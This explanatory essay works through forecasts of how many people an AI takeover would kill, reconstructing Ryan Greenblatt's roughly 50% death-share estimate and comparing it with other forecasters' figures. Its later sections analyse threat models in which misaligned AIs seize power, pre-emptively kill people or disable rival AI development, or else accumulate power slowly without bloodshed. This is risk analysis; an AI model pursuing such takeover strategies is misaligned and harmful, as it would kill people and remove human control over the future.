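# How many people an AI takeover would kill, and how to compare it with human extinction

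## What counts as takeover, death, extinction and doom

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems that act against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power over Earth's civilisation. People who forecast such catastrophes usually give a single probability, informally called p(doom), which has no agreed definition. Two forecasters can both say "20% doom" when one means a 20% chance that every human dies and the other means a 20% chance that people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have no further say in what happens to the world. The expected death tolls implied by their forecasts can differ by more than a billion.

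Published forecasts differ in the same way. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The year before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance, but of things going "really, really badly", as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Amodei's as 10–25%. She also restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", shortening the forecast by about six years. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk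 Spectrum*, describe the same range of meanings and add that many experts give no time frame.

Shendruk's main complaint is that these numbers are hunches, not statistics, because nobody has data on AI-caused extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN much the same about everyone who gives a figure. That is a good reason not to rely heavily on the numbers, but the definitions still matter, because a hunch that everyone will die and a hunch that humans will lose control are about different events.

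### Greenblatt's definitions

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that an AI takeover would kill around half of the people now alive. That estimate depends on his definitions, which are more careful than most and are set out in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, partly in the footnotes.

Greenblatt counts AIs as misaligned if they end up "egregiously going against the intentions of their developer" and no other human group controls them. The second condition excludes cases such as a general stealing a model and using it to run a coup. The model would be working against its developer, but the general would be in charge, so it would be a human coup.

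A takeover happens when misaligned AIs seize effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation. Greenblatt excludes two kinds of outcome. The first is an AI acquiring its power by paying or trading with humans and largely keeping its side of the deals. An AI that bought up nearly all land and companies at honest prices would therefore not have taken over. "Largely" is imprecise, since an AI might keep its small promises and break the most important one. The second excluded outcome is a world in which digital post-humans, such as emulations of human minds, hold an appreciable fraction of the power.

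Greenblatt defines death more broadly than usual. He also counts people as dead if they are modified without their informed consent in a way that they would consider at least as bad as death, or that in effect turns them into an extremely different person. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain so that they highly approve of the AI. Uploading a person, which means running a digital copy of their brain on a computer, counts as death only if they did not consent and would not be fine with it on reflection. This includes people who would object only because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. Greenblatt notes separately that people could meet fates that don't count as death but are just as bad.

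Extinction means that "literally every human in this universe is dead", in the sense of death just given. It must result from the takeover and happen within 300 years of it. It still counts as extinction if an AI later simulates new human-like beings with no real connection to the people now alive. Greenblatt does not count it as extinction if humans make an informed choice to stop existing when they could have gone on, or to change themselves into something very inhuman. Because he takes seriously the possibility that the world is a simulation, he specifies that his estimates describe what would happen in the base reality, or in the simulation if it kept running faithfully.

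Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their collective future. A takeover that leaves survivors disempowers them, but an AI that bought land and companies honestly could leave people just as powerless without a takeover in Greenblatt's sense. A forecast of takeover in that sense is therefore narrower than a forecast that humans lose control.

Policy documents tend to prefer the phrase "loss of control", which can cover outcomes of very different severity. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that, read literally, this also covers a world in which nobody is left to regain control. The *Playbook* separates "bounded" loss of control from a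 "strict" kind, in which the damage is extreme and nobody can contain it, notably extinction. Reading strict loss of control as ordinary disempowerment would greatly understate its severity.

### Hard cases

Suppose an AI scans every brain on Earth, destroys the bodies and stores the scans without ever running them. Most people would presumably object, on reflection, to a pause with no end, so by Greenblatt's test they are dead. If the storage instead lasted two centuries and were followed by a good life, someone who would happily accept that seems to count as alive, even while in storage. An AI might have a reason to store people this way. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that if outside parties would reward an AI for preserving humans, some of them might prefer a "pristine stasis copy" to a population that had gone on changing for millions of years.

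Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define extinction biologically, as the point when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. If everyone on Earth willingly moved into computers and lived well there, the species would be extinct by this definition, although nobody would have died by Greenblatt's. They assume that biological extinction ends humanity's prospects, and say that anyone who wants to allow for successors has to define continuity and revise the classification.

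Now take a few thousand people in a sealed shelter while AI-run industry boils the oceans outside. Greenblatt raises this possibility himself, because an AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive might preserve the humans and not the planet. With 5,000 survivors out of eight billion, 99.99994% of people have died, and both definitions still return the answer "not extinct". A forecaster who draws the line at a few thousand survivors instead of zero could answer the other way. The threshold decides the whole classification here and makes almost no difference to the death toll. (Whether life in the shelter is itself as bad as death is a further question, about how to value the outcome.)

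Conversely, a takeover could cause extinction without cutting any existing life short. Suppose nobody is killed after a takeover, but births almost stop and the last person dies two hundred years later. This is extinction under Greenblatt's definition if the takeover caused it and people did not choose it, yet everyone alive on the day of the takeover could still live a full natural life. Slower declines fall outside the 300-year limit. For example, a population of eight billion that halved every thirty years would still number about eight million after three centuries. Sienicki and Sienicki add that losing the ability to reproduce is not the same as completed extinction, since whether one leads to the other depends on assumptions about biology and the technology that remains. They also distinguish surviving for a stated period from avoiding extinction in the end.

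Humanity might also choose to end. Greenblatt does not count this as death if the choice is informed and people could have persisted, whereas the biological test makes no exception for consent. Greenblatt's exemption is hard to apply after a takeover because the AI would control much of what people know. Rewiring people's brains to make them agree counts as death under Greenblatt's definition, while a free decision after an honest account of the options does not. A century of skilful persuasion falls between these cases, and whether it counts depends largely on what "informed" means.

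### Deaths, survival and control

The hard cases can count as doom in one sense but not in another because a single probability of doom combines three questions: how many people die, whether the species survives, and who controls the future. Any answer to one is compatible with several answers to the others.

| Outcome | People now alive who die because of it | Does the species survive? | Who controls the future? |
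|---|---|---|---|
| AIs seize power without bloodshed and keep people comfortable | Almost none | Yes | AIs |
| An AI releases a plague in a failed bid for power; survivors shut it down and rebuild | Nine in ten | Yes | Humans |
| AIs seize power, births stop, the last person dies after 200 years | Few or none | No | AIs |
| AIs seize power and kill everyone | All | No | AIs |

The plague in the second row is not a takeover by Greenblatt's definition, because the AI never gets effectively all power. If a later attempt succeeded, he would count the plague's deaths among those on the way to takeover.

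Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, distinguishes losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from most people dying. If people build it without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it". He adds a weaker claim, that most people could die in that case, which someone could reject while still expecting the loss of control.

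Sienicki and Sienicki draw a similar distinction, describing the state of humanity along three dimensions: biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. Capacity covers the organisation, technology and institutions that people need to sustain or restore a viable human future. Agency is people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. The worst outcomes on these dimensions are, respectively, extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. These outcomes can overlap and need not follow a particular order. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster, because people could hand over one decision after another to systems that seem more reliable until they have no realistic way to take the decisions back.

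They argue from two cases that deaths alone cannot measure severity. A large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered, so an outcome with no deaths can still be one of the endpoints. An outcome with billions of deaths need not be one, because the survivors could be able to recover. Two catastrophes with the same toll can also lead to very different futures if one leaves knowledge and the ability to cooperate intact and the other permanently destroys them. As they point out, even a description of the survivors' condition on a given day cannot establish permanence, because that depends on which routes to recovery are still open.

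Grey and Segerie also classify risks partly by whether humanity could recover. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. Their historical example is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. They call a risk existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. This includes a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, so such a regime could rank above a plague that killed far more people.

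The two cases show that a death toll leaves something out, but not how much that omission matters. Anyone who considers bloodless disempowerment as grave as a catastrophe that kills billions must care a great deal about humanity's long-term potential, or about self-government for its own sake, and many people care more about whether they and their children live. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that any judgement about agency depends on which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. They give agency a notional scale from 0 to 1 and say that nobody has calibrated it. The scale also doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people. This is a problem because if one dictator commanded obedient AIs, a human would be in control but almost everybody else would be disempowered.

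### Conditional probability and expected deaths

A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming another has happened. The probability of extinction given takeover, written P(extinction | takeover), can be high even when extinction is unlikely overall, because takeover may be unlikely. The probability that both happen is P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover).

An expected value is an average over all the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Return to the two forecasters, and suppose that both put the chance of a takeover at 20%. The first is certain that a takeover would kill everyone. The second, when pressed, divides takeovers into three groups: a 10% chance that everyone dies, a 30% chance that 40% of people die, and a 60% chance that nobody does. The second forecaster's death share, the average fraction of people now alive who would die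 if a takeover happened, is

(0.1 × 100%) + (0.3 × 40%) + (0.6 × 0%) = 22%.

Multiplying by the 20% chance of takeover and a population of eight billion gives 352 million expected deaths. The same calculation gives 1.6 billion for the first forecaster. The two forecasters assign the same probability to humans losing control in a takeover, but their probabilities of extinction by takeover, 20% and 2%, differ by a factor of ten.

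Expected deaths are a probability-weighted average across scenarios, not a prediction of how many people will die. The second forecaster's figure is 352 million, but the toll in each scenario is zero, 3.2 billion or eight billion. The average is useful for comparing risks and remedies, but it doesn't show how likely each toll is, or whether extinction has any probability.

Sienicki and Sienicki give the general formula for expected loss as P(E) × E[L | E], where P(E) is the probability of an event E, such as takeover, and E[L | E] is the average loss L if that event occurs. The formula holds only if the loss is zero whenever the event does not occur. Deaths from AI don't meet that condition, because a terrorist could use an obedient AI to make a pathogen, and a failed bid for power could kill millions without a takeover. Those deaths must be added as a separate term.

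Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding the separate endpoints. If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding each of extinction, collapse and disempowerment, multiplying these gives a 51% chance of avoiding all three, which is right only if the three are independent. If the same failures would cause all three together, the chance is 80%, and if no two could happen together, it is 40%. Estimates that assume different triggering events, time limits or definitions also cannot be combined directly. For instance, Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk covers a decade, while Greenblatt's covers the 300 years after a takeover.

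## Turning a probability of takeover into expected deaths

The usual formula for expected deaths from an AI takeover has three factors:

expected deaths = probability of takeover × death share × world population.

It leaves out the deaths that AI causes without a takeover. To include them, write p for the probability of takeover, s for the death share, r for the average fraction of people whom AI kills if there is no takeover, and N for the population. Then

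expected deaths = (p × s × N) + ((1 − p) × r × N).

Deaths from a failed attempt count towards s if a later attempt succeeds, and towards r if none ever does. A measure that makes failed attempts less deadly therefore lowers both s and r, even if it doesn't change p.

### Christiano's figures from 2023

Few people have given numbers for both terms. Paul Christiano did in 2023, and his estimates, though dated, show how much the short formula can miss. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points for AI systems that humans build and 7 for smarter systems that those AIs build later. He put 11% on most humans dying because of a takeover within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and another 9% on most humans dying in the same period for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism.

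These are probabilities that more than half of humanity dies, which is not quite what the formula needs. But Christiano said that his probability of that event was fairly close to the fraction of people he expected to die, so one can stand in for the other. The death share is then 11/22, or 50%, and r is 9/78, or about 11.5%. With eight billion people, the two terms are

0.22 × 0.50 × 8 billion = 880 million, and

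0.78 × 0.115 × 8 billion = about 720 million.

The short formula would leave out 720 million of the 1.6 billion expected deaths, or 45%. It is debatable how many of those 720 million to blame on AI. Christiano expected AI to speed up technological change so much that something else might kill people soon afterwards, and he would not have described those deaths as "from AI".

His headline figure was much higher. Fortune (2023) quoted him saying on a podcast that the chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI was perhaps 50-50, and the chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead was 10 to 20%. Some people misread those numbers, so Christiano published a breakdown. The figure closest to 50% was a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. This included the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes and 15% for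 failures such as a permanent dystopia. Anyone who took the podcast's 50% to mean extinction would have calculated four billion expected deaths, two and a half times what his own figures imply.

Christiano asked readers to treat all of these numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another for the same question. So the 11.5% above is far too precise. His figures support only the conclusion that he expected roughly as many deaths without a takeover as with one.

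### How Greenblatt reaches 50%

Christiano's death share is the ratio of two guesses. Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research is more structured because he separates deaths from industrial expansion, from an AI that wants to kill or alter people, and from the takeover itself. All his figures are conditional on takeover.

Industrial expansion here means very fast growth of AI-run industry, which could make Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, for instance by boiling the oceans. Greenblatt thinks that AIs with effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing everyone, probably in this way. But keeping people alive would be so cheap for them that a small motivation, such as a willingness to spend a billionth of their resources on it, could be enough. He puts the chance that such a motivation exists at 85%. He also gives a 20% chance that it would not suffice,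 because the AIs are in a hurry, are racing one another, or never get round to acting on it. So the chance that a small motivation exists and suffices is

0.85 × 0.80 = 68%,

which he rounds to 70%.

He then makes two adjustments. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a large motivation, meaning that AIs would spend more than a thousandth of their resources on keeping humans alive. Since this would probably overwhelm the reasons for failure, he lowers the 20% to 15%. That cut is about right, because if a large motivation always overwhelms the reasons for failure and is independent of them, 20% × 0.70 = 14% remains. The chance that people are safe from expansion rises to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%, so they are not safe in the other 28% of takeovers.

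The other adjustment is for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. Greenblatt says only that this helps "a little bit more", and settles on a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people. Lowering the estimate from 28% to 25% removes about one in ten of the dangerous cases. He expects a small effect because, if several AIs hold power and some want fast expansion, it will happen unless the others coordinate or fight to stop it.

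Within that 25%, he puts extinction at 15%. Nothing earlier in the calculation produces this number. It implies that when expansion kills a high fraction of people, it kills all of them 60% of the time. He then adds up the expected deaths from expansion:

- 15 percentage points from extinction.
- 7 points from the 10% of takeovers in which expansion kills a high fraction of people but not everyone. For the numbers to work, an average of 70% must die in these.
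- About 7 points from the other 75% of takeovers, in which a smaller fraction die, about 9% on average.

This makes 29%, which he rounds to 30%.

The remaining inputs are judgements. Greenblatt gives an 8% chance that AIs kill many people because they actively want to kill them, or to change them in a way that amounts to killing them, and a 4% chance of extinction. He guesses that the takeover itself kills 25% of people on average and causes extinction 5% of the time. These last two figures are for cases in which industrial expansion does not cause extinction, so that he doesn't count the same extinction twice.

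His final step is short. He puts extinction at about 25%, says that about 35% of people die in the other 75% of cases, and gets

25% + (0.75 × 35%) = 51%,

or around 50% expected deaths.

### Checking the arithmetic

Greenblatt doesn't show how he gets the 25% and the 35% from his earlier figures, but both are easy to check. If the causes of extinction are independent, humanity escapes all of them with probability 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.78, so the probability of extinction is about 22%. Adding the three probabilities (15%, 4% and 5%) gives 24%, so Greenblatt's 25% is rounded up a little.

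The 35% takes more work, because some of the deaths in his inputs are deaths in extinctions, which have to come out first.

- Expansion accounts for 14 points of deaths outside its own extinctions, spread over the 85% of takeovers in which it does not cause one. That is 16.5%.
- The takeover itself kills 25% on average, of which 5 points are extinction. The other 20 points, spread over 95% of cases, make 21%.
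- A wish to kill or alter people leads to many deaths but not extinction in 4% of takeovers. If "many" means 70%, as above, that adds about 3%.

Simply summing these percentages would count some deaths more than once. If the causes are independent, the chance that a given person survives all of them is 0.835 × 0.79 × 0.97 = 0.64, so 36% of people die. The total is then 22% + (0.78 × 36%) = 50%. Greenblatt rounded one number up and the other down, and his total is fine.

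Assuming independence affects the estimate more than any of the rounding does. The AIs that kill people to win power may be the same ones that would later let people die in the expansion, in which case the deaths overlap. If extinction stays at 22%, total expected deaths fall to about 39% with as much overlap as possible and rise to about 54% with none.

### Changing one input at a time

The same reconstruction shows which guesses the answer depends on. Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the rest the same, including the one-in-ten allowance for AIs that don't expand quickly. When the chance of danger from expansion changes, extinction still makes up 60% of the cases in which a high fraction of people die.

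| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Expected deaths, given takeover | Extinction, given takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 22% |
| Small motivation is certain, not 85% likely | 44% | 16% |
| Small motivation is 50% likely | 65% | 37% |
| Small motivation is 12.5% likely | 81% | 53% |
| Small motivation fails half the time, not 15% | 65% | 37% |
| Expansion causes extinction in 5% of takeovers, not 15% | 48% | 13% |
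| Expansion causes extinction in 25% of takeovers | 52% | 32% |
| No AI wants to kill or alter people | 47% | 19% |
| The takeover itself kills nobody | 34% | 18% |
| The takeover itself kills 50% on average, not 25%; its extinction risk stays at 5% | 67% | 22% |

The 12.5% is the midpoint of 10–15%, which one commenter on Greenblatt's notes said was the highest probability they could honestly give to AIs caring about humans even a little. Changing that estimate alone raises expected deaths from 50% to 81%, not far below the 89% that John Clark Levin reaches by a different method.

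Being certain that the AI has a small motivation to spare people lowers expected deaths only to 44%, because the motivation can still fail and because people can die before the AI has secured its power. Greenblatt thinks a very small motivation would do little to reduce deaths in the takeover itself, since an AI that cares that little would still kill people if this improved its chances of success. The violence of the takeover therefore affects the death toll about as much as the AI's attitude afterwards, but it has much less effect on the chance of extinction.

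The split between mass death and extinction affects the probability of extinction much more than it affects expected deaths. If expansion causes extinction in 25% of takeovers instead of 5%, the total probability of extinction more than doubles, from 13% to 32%, but expected deaths rise only from 48% to 52%.

### Greenblatt's earlier and later figures

Greenblatt has changed his mind several times. In 2023 he commented on Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, which argues that an AI truly indifferent to humans would kill them. Conditional on takeover, he gave a 50% chance that more than 99% of people would be killed, and a two-thirds chance that, in that case, everyone would be. Together these give a 33% chance of extinction conditional on takeover. When someone asked why the 50% was so high, he said he was now feeling "more like 1⁄3 ish".

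He later edited the comment to say that mass death and extinction were notably less likely than he had written: perhaps 40% for more than half of people dying and 20% for more than 99%. The edited figures don't determine a death share. At one extreme, 99% die in a fifth of takeovers, just over half die in another fifth, and nobody dies in the rest, which gives 30%. At the other extreme, the same probabilities allow 70%. His 2025 estimate of 50% is in the middle of that range. (His definition of death differed slightly too. In 2023 he did not count people whose brains an AI preserved and who were later revived.)

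Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic after publishing the 2025 estimate. In a reply to a comment on the Redwood Research notes, he put the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something similarly bad to them, at maybe 35%. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at maybe 25%, and attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what counts as extinction. He did not recalculate the total. If the 25% refers to expansion alone, as the original 15% did, putting both new numbers into the reconstruction gives expected deaths of about 57% and about a 32% chance of extinction.

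In the same reply, Greenblatt divides the 85% for small motivation into parts. He gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave about a 75% chance that other parties would offer them enough to do so, provided that the AIs care about such deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one holds is 1 − (0.65 × 0.25) = 84%, close to the original 85%. But Greenblatt accepts that they are correlated, which lowers the figure, and the conditions on the 75% lower it further. In another reply in the same discussion, he gave roughly 50% for AIs being slightly kind. Because this input differs by 15 percentage points between the two comments, a death share based on it can't be accurate to the nearest ten points.

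### From a death share to a number of people

Greenblatt's notes don't say how likely a takeover is. Buck Shlegeris, his colleague at Redwood Research, supplied that factor in 2026. When a reader asked for his chance of human extinction in the next ten years, Shlegeris answered that he put AI takeover in that period at about 35% and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Taking "mostly agreed" as full agreement gives

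0.35 × 0.50 = 17.5% of humanity, or 1.4 billion people.

The chance of a takeover in the next ten years that leads to extinction would be 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9%. Shlegeris did not state either result. If he agrees with Greenblatt less closely than assumed here, expected deaths could be anywhere from about 950 million to 2.3 billion, based on the lowest and highest death shares in the table above (34% and 81%).

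Shlegeris's ten-year window is for the takeover, and the deaths come later, so it would also be wrong to say that he expects 1.4 billion deaths within ten years. Greenblatt's original estimate has a 300-year limit for extinction but none for other deaths. When the same reader asked him about this, he said he had imagined most deaths happening within a few years, while full extinction might take considerably longer.

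If a takeover is equally likely at any moment in the ten years and the deaths are spread evenly over the three years after it, 85% of the deaths, about 1.2 billion, fall inside the ten-year window. The number is lower if takeover is more likely towards the end of the decade. The cutoff makes a modest difference to total deaths, but it could make a large difference for extinction, because the last survivors might outlive the window by decades.

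The 1.4 billion estimate also omits takeovers after the first ten years and all deaths in worlds without a takeover. Shlegeris called takeover the main reason he expects massive fatalities in the next decade, so he presumably thinks the formula's second term is smaller than the first. The two terms are nearly equal under Christiano's 2023 figures.

### Comparing other estimates

Most public forecasts can't go into the formula. Axios lists a p(doom) of around 20% for Elon Musk and 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, without saying whether either figure means takeover, extinction or something else. Surveys that combine extinction and disempowerment in one question have the same problem. Other estimates specify a different event from the one Greenblatt used.

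The philosopher Will MacAskill gave his estimate in May 2026, in the discussion of Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (longtermists give great weight to effects on the far future). He thinks humanity has a more than 50% chance of surviving past 2100 if AI disempowers it, and said he might put the chance at 80% or more. The 80% is close to Greenblatt's 75% chance of avoiding extinction, but the two estimates have different conditions. MacAskill thinks that in most cases of disempowerment people in general would "feel pretty fine with it", and many of those cases might not be takeovers in Greenblatt's sense. If half of all disempowerments were peaceful and never led to extinction, a 20% chance of extinction overall would mean a 40% chance in the other half, well above Greenblatt's 25%.

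MacAskill's estimate doesn't give the share of people who would die either, because humanity could survive with eight billion members or with a few thousand. It can only provide a lower limit on expected deaths. If extinction by 2100 has a 20% probability, expected deaths given disempowerment are at least roughly 20% of humanity.

Another approach starts from history instead of AIs' motives. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected reference classes, which are sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) might resemble, and looked at how often they ended badly. One class is the appearance of a much more intelligent species. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out shortly after humans arrived, so a naive reading would give humans a 50% chance of extinction. But humans are only one of eight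 species of great ape, and he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing the 50% by eight gives 6%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

He treated inventions that once seemed threatening, known extinction threats such as asteroids, and several other classes in a similar way. His estimate of the chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. The weighted arithmetic mean was about 4%, more than a hundred times the weighted geometric mean of about 0.03%, and he did not present either as final.

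His range for AI control over the resources that humans now have was 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% and 26%. He concluded that the expected degree of AGI control was far higher than the chance of extinction. This broadly agrees with the view that humans could lose control without dying out, but "control" here is mostly a share of resources, not a probability. His comparisons include the share of land that humans use and the share of assets that companies and governments own. If AI were certain to control a fifth of everything, that would not be a takeover, and the formula should not count it as a 20% chance of one.

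Dividing his extinction figure by his control figure does not give P(extinction | takeover), because the control figure is not the probability of a takeover. The result is 24% with the arithmetic means, which is almost exactly Greenblatt's answer, and 0.1% with the geometric means.

The table lists these estimates together. The death shares for Christiano and for Greenblatt's later comment are inferred from other figures they gave.

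| Estimate | Conditional on | Main figures | Death share given takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 (history) | Nothing | Takeover 22%; most people die because of takeover 11%, for other reasons 9% | About 50% |
| Freitas-Groff, 2023 (history) | Nothing | Extinction by 2070, means of 0.03% and 4%; AI control of resources, means of 16% and 26% | None |
| Greenblatt, 2023 (history) | Takeover | More than 99% die: 50%; everyone dies: 33% | At least 50% |
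| Greenblatt, edit to the 2023 comment | Takeover | More than half die: 40%; more than 99% die: 20% | 30–70% |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | Takeover | Extinction 25% | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, later comment | Takeover | Expansion kills more than half: 35%; effective extinction: 25% | About 57% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | Nothing | Takeover within ten years 35% | Greenblatt's, mostly |
| MacAskill, May 2026 | Disempowerment | Species continues past 2100: over 50%, maybe 80% or more | None |
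| Hubinger, September 2026 | Nothing | AI kills all humans within a decade: over 10% | None |

Evan Hubinger's figure, which Fortune (2026) also reported, already includes the chance that nothing terrible happens, so multiplying it by a probability of takeover would be a mistake. It implies more than 800 million expected deaths, which is a minimum because it excludes catastrophes with survivors. If all of his extinction risk came from takeover, and Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given takeover were right, Hubinger's figure would imply a more than 40% chance of takeover. Greenblatt's estimate of the share of people a takeover would kill would then put expected deaths above 1.6 billion. Greenblatt also thinks full extinction could take much longer than a few years, so the chance of takeover would have to be even higher to give a 10% chance of complete extinction within the decade.

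## How many would die in the struggle for control

Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself would kill 25% of people on average, and this is one of the inputs that most affect his death share. The guess is very uncertain, and he says in his notes for Redwood Research that the toll could be most of humanity or almost no one. The 25% includes people whom AIs kill to win power, people they kill afterwards because their hold on power is insecure, and people who die in failed attempts before one succeeds.

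### Why killing might help an AI win

An AI far more capable than all of humanity could take power whatever people did, so it would not need to kill them first. An AI only slightly more capable would have to worry about how people might respond. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes mentioned missile strikes, sabotage and the building of a competing AI. Killing most people early would remove all these threats at once, and the rest of the AI's plan would depend much less on guesses about human behaviour. The commenter considered this by far the most plausible path to total or near-total extinction.

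Greenblatt accepts much of this. In the Redwood Research notes, he says weaker AIs are likely to kill a higher fraction of people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. Humans would also slightly threaten an AI that held most but not all of the power, and killing most of them might improve its chances of staying in charge.

*The simplest case for AI catastrophe* (2026), by the blogger Linch, stresses that the earliest superhuman AIs may reasonably fear that humans will develop rival superintelligences, and so may kill people pre-emptively or "otherwise decapitate human capabilities". The second option could kill far fewer people, because building an advanced AI takes specialised chip factories, large data centres and a fairly small number of experts. An AI that wanted no rivals could seize or destroy those and leave nearly everyone else alive. Fear of rivals would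 give it a reason for mass killing only if it doubted that it could find and control everything needed to build one.

Competition between AIs makes waiting riskier. Suppose a slow plan would have a 90% chance of success and cause few deaths, while a violent plan that an AI could start today would have a 60% chance. An AI with no competitors should wait, even if it is indifferent to the deaths. But if it thinks there is an even chance that another AI will seize power first, the slow plan's chance of success falls to 45%, below that of the violent plan. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes made this argument and added that it also applies to obedient AIs with different human masters. A war between obedient AIs would not be an AI takeover. Linch points out that a war between AIs could also kill people whom neither side was targeting, much as the first Gulf War killed bats.

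The number of AIs also matters to Greenblatt because mass death might help a rogue AI in an unusual position even if it would not help a typical one, and with more AIs, at least one is more likely to be in such a position. If each of twenty rogue AIs had an independent 5% chance of being able to gain from mass killing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one could. Independence is doubtful, since many of the AIs might be copies of one model in similar circumstances. An AI that needed people alive would also have a reason to stop another AI from killing them.

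### Why it might not

Greenblatt's main reply is that an AI can often do better by accumulating power slowly. His example is *AI 2027*, a detailed takeover scenario from 2025, in which the AI kills people only at the end. By then, he says, the killing makes almost no difference to its chances of success. Mass killing at any earlier point would have added uncertainty and risked a stronger human response, when the AI could instead keep gaining influence. He also suggests in the Redwood Research notes that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies through a transitional period.

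To the commenter who expected extermination, a bloodless takeover seemed plausible only if a single AI became overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, which Greenblatt thinks is relatively unlikely. An AI could instead avoid bloodshed by accumulating power gradually, but people would have to miss what was happening, or tolerate it, for a long time. If they found out halfway, the AI would have to act quickly while still weak, making the takeover less likely to succeed and possibly much bloodier.

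Greenblatt also asks about the "marginal returns to death", meaning how much an AI's chances improve if it kills 90% of people instead of 30%. Nobody has a good answer. If the first 30% included most of the people able to resist, killing another 60% might add little to the AI's chances.

The commenter who worried about competition thought a deadly takeover was much more likely because nuclear weapons already exist and an AI might be able to provoke their use. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill well under half of humanity, and guessed less than 25%. He thought the explosions would directly kill fewer than a billion people and saw no strong argument that nuclear winter, the cooling caused by soot from burning cities, would kill far more. The commenter agreed that their information was probably out of date. Even so, 25% of humanity is two billion people, so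 a nuclear exchange alone could kill as many people as Greenblatt's average for the whole struggle.

### The coup analogy

Greenblatt's average isn't higher partly because human coups usually kill a very small fraction of a country's people. He calls them "surprisingly bloodless" and says avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for the plotters. He thinks this also applies to AI.

Several people objected that a human usurper needs somebody to rule. Killing the population destroys much of what the plotters are trying to win, whereas an AI may have no use for subjects. Greenblatt replied that rulers of countries whose wealth comes mostly from minerals also need very few citizens. His reply would be more convincing if he showed that coups in such countries are no bloodier than elsewhere. He also concedes that indiscriminate killing does little for human plotters but might help an AI.

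Besides needing subjects, plotters have another reason to avoid mass killing. A coup works by taking over an existing chain of command, and soldiers and officials mostly go on obeying unless something shocks them into refusing, as a massacre could. An AI that relied on human soldiers, engineers and civil servants to carry out its orders would have the same reason for restraint, even if it had no long-term use for any of them.

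An AI might also need people to keep the electricity on. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments behind opposing views of AI risk, records one speaker's case that AI will become superintelligent before it can maintain itself without human infrastructure. If civilisation collapsed in the meantime, the AI would die out and some humans would survive. This is a good reason to doubt that a competent AI would deliberately kill large numbers of people in the near future. The argument is weaker for the long run, because an AI that understood its dependence could wait until robots could run the power stations and factories.

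This kind of restraint therefore ends when AIs no longer need people. If humans can no longer defeat them by then, AIs have no military need to kill anyone. The worst period would be one in which AIs no longer need humans but humans could still defeat them. That period might never occur if AIs gain overwhelming political and military influence before robots are good enough to replace people, but it could last for years if the robots come first.

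A coup also takes place in one country, while a world takeover would have to defeat or win over every government, including nine with nuclear weapons. Large wars are an obvious alternative comparison. Greenblatt calculates that a catastrophe as deadly as the Second World War, relative to population, would kill about 300 million people today, or roughly 4% of humanity. That is well above the share implied by coups and well below his 25%.

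### RAND's study of three ways to kill everyone

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, pandemics or deliberate changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They counted only extinction, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society.

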